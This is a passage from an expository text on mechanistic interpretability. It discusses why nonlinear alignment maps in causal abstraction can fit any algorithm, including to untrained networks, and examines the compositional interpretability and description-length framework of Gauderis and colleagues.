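Distributed alignment search normally allows only orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), and the rival doesn't fit under any of them. An orthogonal swap replaces the part of $h$ that lies in some subspace. For the output to follow $t$, the projection of the output weights $(1,1,0)$ onto that subspace would have to be $(0,1,1)$. This is impossible because the two vectors are different but have the same length, and a projection that changes a vector always shortens it. So the choice of which linear maps to allow can decide which algorithm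 the network "implements".

With nonlinear maps, we can fit an absurd algorithm to the same network. Suppose the algorithm computes $p=yz$ and then $x+y+p/y$. The map $\phi(h)=(h_1,\;h_2h_3,\;h_3)$ takes the base's $h$ to $(3,6,2)$. Replacing 6 with the source's product, 10, and converting back gives $(3,5,2)$. The output is 8, and the algorithm also predicts $1+2+10/2=8$. The interchange accuracy is again 100%, although the network never multiplies or divides its inputs by one another.

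### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
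- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits what "any algorithm" means, because the algorithm must give the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes.

The proof gives every activation that can occur a new code in which any single coordinate identifies the activation, so we can look up the value of any variable from one coordinate. Swapping coordinates between two different activations creates a combination that doesn't occur in an ordinary run. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation, so we choose one that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. A suitable activation is always available because there are only countably many combinations, while the activations that lead to a given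 answer include a continuous region. The alignment map therefore selects the answer before the later layers produce it.

Without the assumption that no two inputs share an activation, even an unrestricted map can fail. In the XOR network, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same hidden activation, so no map can find a variable there that represents $x$. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the assumption with probability 1 if their activations are exact real numbers. But computers have limited precision. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can't identify each of a million texts by itself, and a practical map would have to spread the code over several coordinates.

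The assumption that every answer is reachable can also fail, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### Untrained models that pass the test

The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared the identity map, orthogonal maps, and nonlinear maps made from invertible neural networks of various sizes.

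Their first task was to decide whether two comparisons, $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$, had the same answer, where each $x_i$ was a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and tested whether it first computed one or both comparisons. With orthogonal maps, the interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

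For an algorithm that begins by copying $x_1$, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, including the nonlinear ones. Further experiments suggested that the hidden layers contained $x_1$ but the maps were too small to use it.

The second task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the section on circuits. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger of the four Pythia models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of all four sizes. This is possible because the test scores a model only after a swap, and the map can send the swapped activation to one that happens to produce the right name.

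The researchers also tested versions of the largest model saved during training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage. The orthogonal map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance but was sometimes higher, so a linear map may also compute part of the task itself.

In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. As a control, Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing. Even complex maps then failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

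The most direct test used networks whose algorithm was known. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the answers to three comparisons. The expressions $(a\wedge b)\vee(b\wedge c)$ and $b\wedge(a\vee c)$ always have the same value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the steps of the first expression and others to use those of the second, then tried to match each network to both algorithms. With orthogonal maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored almost 100%, while the other scored about 75% on the first kind of network and 65% on the second. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

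This supports the use of linear maps, but the training method favoured them by storing each intermediate step in its own set of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it. The experiment doesn't show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm in a network that stored the same steps nonlinearly.

### What should limit the map

Causal abstraction needs some restriction on the map, and that restriction becomes part of the hypothesis. If we allow only orthogonal maps, we are testing both that the network uses a certain algorithm and that it stores the algorithm's variables in perpendicular subspaces. If the test fails, either claim could be false. For example, if a network stores one variable as the length of a vector and another as its angle, no rotation can put them in separate coordinates, so the test can fail even if the proposed algorithm is correct. Allowing nonlinear maps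 solves this problem but also lets the test pass for algorithms the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

They suggest that a good map should also work on inputs unlike those used to train it. This helps in the test with new names, where a map that relies on memorised names should fail. But generalisation isn't enough, because the map for the absurd multiplication algorithm also works for all positive numbers. That map is an exact formula and memorises nothing. In the experiment with known algorithms, the nonlinear maps fitted both algorithms even though the test inputs were new random lists of numbers.

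Powerful probes raised the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues point out that neither control tasks nor measures of a probe's complexity settled the debate. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise a compromise between accuracy and complexity.

An untrained network is a useful control here, as it is for probes, but we can't use it to tell which of two algorithms for the same task a trained network has learned. To do that, we need to limit the map itself.

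### Structure and behaviour

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) starts from the network's structure instead of a proposed algorithm. It distinguishes the network's *syntax*, a diagram of boxes connected by wires, from its *semantics*, the functions that the boxes compute. A map $F$ assigns a function to every box, and connecting these functions according to the diagram gives the function of the whole network.

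A *compositional interpretation* explains the network in two ways. One explanation, $I_S$, labels the boxes in the diagram, while the other, $I_C$, labels the functions. The labels must agree, so that

$$I_S=I_C\circ F.$$

This is the commuting square again, but two of its corners coincide. Labelling a box directly must give the same result as working out its function and labelling that. For example, we can draw the addition of three numbers as two boxes, one that adds $x$ and $y$ and one that adds $z$ to the result. Both boxes compute the same function, so they must have the same label, such as "adds its two inputs". If we labelled one "adds" and the other "compares", at least one label would be wrong.

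Agreement is easy to achieve. For any way of labelling functions, we can simply give each box the label of its function. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that "a mathematical function" is a valid label for every box but tells us nothing. They therefore also require *compositional faithfulness*, which means that we can reconstruct each box's function from its label. If $I_C^*$ is the reconstruction and $d$ measures the distance between functions, every box $f$ must satisfy

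$$d\big(F(f),\,I_C^*(I_S(f))\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

"Adds its two inputs" passes this test, but "combines its two inputs" doesn't, because it could also mean multiplication.

In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguished two weaker requirements. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. Gauderis and colleagues argue that compositional faithfulness implies both, because reconstructing every part lets you reconstruct the whole network.

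That is true if the reconstruction is exact, but small errors in the parts can add up to a large error in the whole. Suppose ten boxes in a row each double their input, and each reconstructed box adds an extra 0.01. The final output is then too large by $0.01\times(2^{10}-1)=10.23$. A tolerance for each box therefore guarantees little about the whole network unless we also limit how much later boxes can amplify errors.

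### Shorter descriptions

Many interpretations can be faithful, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the simplest. They measure simplicity by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down. To communicate what a network computes, we could send an explanation and then whatever corrections it needs:

$$L(\text{network's function})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{corrections}).$$

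Since we can inspect the network exactly, they propose to fix how accurate the explanation must be and then look for the shortest one.

We can't directly measure how long an explanation is for a person, because this depends on what the person already knows. Gauderis and colleagues instead prove an upper bound. If $D$ is the diagram, then

$$L(\text{explanation})\le L(D)+\sum_f L(F(f))+L(I_C).$$

The terms on the right are the lengths of the diagram, of the functions in its boxes, and of the rule that translates those functions into human terms. Anyone who has all three parts can produce the explanation, so its shortest description is at most the sum of these lengths plus a fixed overhead. The sum of the first two terms is the *representation complexity*, which we can calculate once we choose a code. The last term is the *interpretation complexity*, which depends on the reader.

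They recommend *compressive refinement*, which means redrawing the diagram to lower its representation complexity without changing what the network computes. Their example is a linear classifier that takes 64 features and gives two scores for the animal in a picture and two for its colour. To measure complexity, they count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
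|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| A hidden layer connected to separate animal and colour boxes | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but with no wire from the hidden layer to the colour box | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 80 bits and makes it clear that the hidden layer concerns only the animal. The step is a valid refinement only if the signal through that wire did not affect the colour scores.

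A shorter diagram may have parts that are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose a *parsimony criterion*, under which a refinement is an improvement if it reduces the representation complexity by at least as much as it increases the interpretation complexity. In the example, the new parts can take up to 80 more bits to explain. But the criterion only means that the sum on the right of the bound does not increase, and lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. If the bound falls from 1,824 to 1,744 bits, the shortest explanation could stay at 300 bits or even get longer.

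They also prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if the code gives one model a shorter description than another only when the first is at least as easy to interpret. With such a code, we could compress the diagram automatically without making it harder to understand. The proof assumes this connection between short descriptions and human understanding, and nobody has shown that it holds for any practical code.

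The paper has no experiments on trained networks. It cites other people's work, such as the weight-sparse transformers described in the previous section, as evidence that compression often produces interpretable parts. It also uses the theorem about compositional sparsity to argue that the diagrams will stay manageable. But that theorem allows a diagram with 20 million logical gates, which no one could understand by reading it.

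### What counts as a failed explanation

In causal abstraction, an explanation fails when a swap gives a different output from the one the algorithm predicts. In compositional interpretation, it fails when a label doesn't let us reconstruct what a box computes. For example, the explanation "it adds the three numbers" has no intermediate variables as a causal model, so there is nothing to swap and it passes as long as the outputs are right. As a compositional interpretation, it passes if we draw the network as one box but fails if we draw two, because it doesn't specify which numbers the network adds first.

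Compositional faithfulness therefore depends on how finely we divide the network, and it doesn't test what happens inside a box. For example, one box could multiply two digits by looking up the answer in a table with 100 entries, while another carries out the multiplication. Both compute the same function, so they must have the same label. Refinement could replace the table with a multiplication circuit, since the circuit computes the same function and may be shorter. The new diagram would then describe a rule that the network doesn't follow.

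The risk grows if a refinement only has to preserve the behaviour of the whole network. Gauderis and colleagues classify attribution graphs, which trace how features in a replacement model affect each other, as refinements of this kind. They acknowledge that parts of the original network may then have no counterpart in the new diagram. Replacing one component at a time makes the result easier to trace back to the network, but can miss mechanisms that span several components.

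We could try to resolve the dilemma about nonlinear maps by choosing the algorithm and alignment map with the shortest combined description length in bits. In the network that adds three numbers, this rules out the multiplication algorithm, because both that algorithm and the map it needs are more complicated.

But a short program can describe a very powerful map. The program could search all possible inputs for those that produced the swapped coordinates, run the algorithm on them, and then search for an unused activation that leads to the right answer. Its length does not depend on the number of inputs. By comparison, an arbitrary rotation of a 1,024-dimensional layer has 523,776 free parameters, which take about 4.2 million bits at 8 bits each. Counting bits alone could therefore favour the map that makes every algorithm fit.

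To prevent this, we would also have to count how much computation the map uses. Gauderis and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary description length is a poor model of what people can understand, because it assumes unlimited computing power. For future work, they suggest epiplexity, a measure that accounts for an observer's limited computing power.

The two approaches could also work together, since causal abstraction needs a proposed algorithm to test and compressive refinement can look for one. We could use refinement to find a simple diagram, then check it with interchange interventions on the original network. The check would detect the case where refinement replaces a table with a multiplication circuit, provided that we test intermediate steps of the multiplication and limit the alignment map.

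### Do networks that generalise have understandable structure?

The hope behind compression is that the patterns a network uses to solve a task are often the concepts people use to understand that task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a version of this as the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, which is roughly that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour if the system has learned explanations of limited complexity. Gauderis and colleagues treat this as a conjecture, and none of their theorems depends on it.

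There is some reason to believe that networks learn regularities people can recognise. A network that works well on new inputs can't just have memorised its training examples, so it must have learned some regularity. In several well-studied cases, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the waves in networks for modular addition, people eventually recognised it. But researchers are more likely to study and publish cases they can understand, so we can't infer from these examples how common recognisable regularities are.

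Even if generalisation requires a short rule, people may not understand what the rule does. Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton, updates a row of black and white cells using a table with eight entries. A single step is easy to follow, but nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting the colour of the middle cell after a million steps. A network could likewise consist of simple parts whose combined effect we can find out only by running it.

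The conjecture is also hard to refute as stated. If people can't understand some behaviour, defenders of the conjecture can say that the behaviour wasn't important or that the explanation was too complex to count. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that the failure of every compressive refinement for a model indicates that the conjecture is false for that model, but the search might have missed a good refinement.

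A more testable version of the conjecture would compare networks with the same architecture and training accuracy, some of which generalise while others have memorised the answers. Researchers could give people equally long explanations of both kinds of network and ask them to predict the effect of changing an internal variable. If the conjecture is right, people should make better predictions about the networks that generalise.
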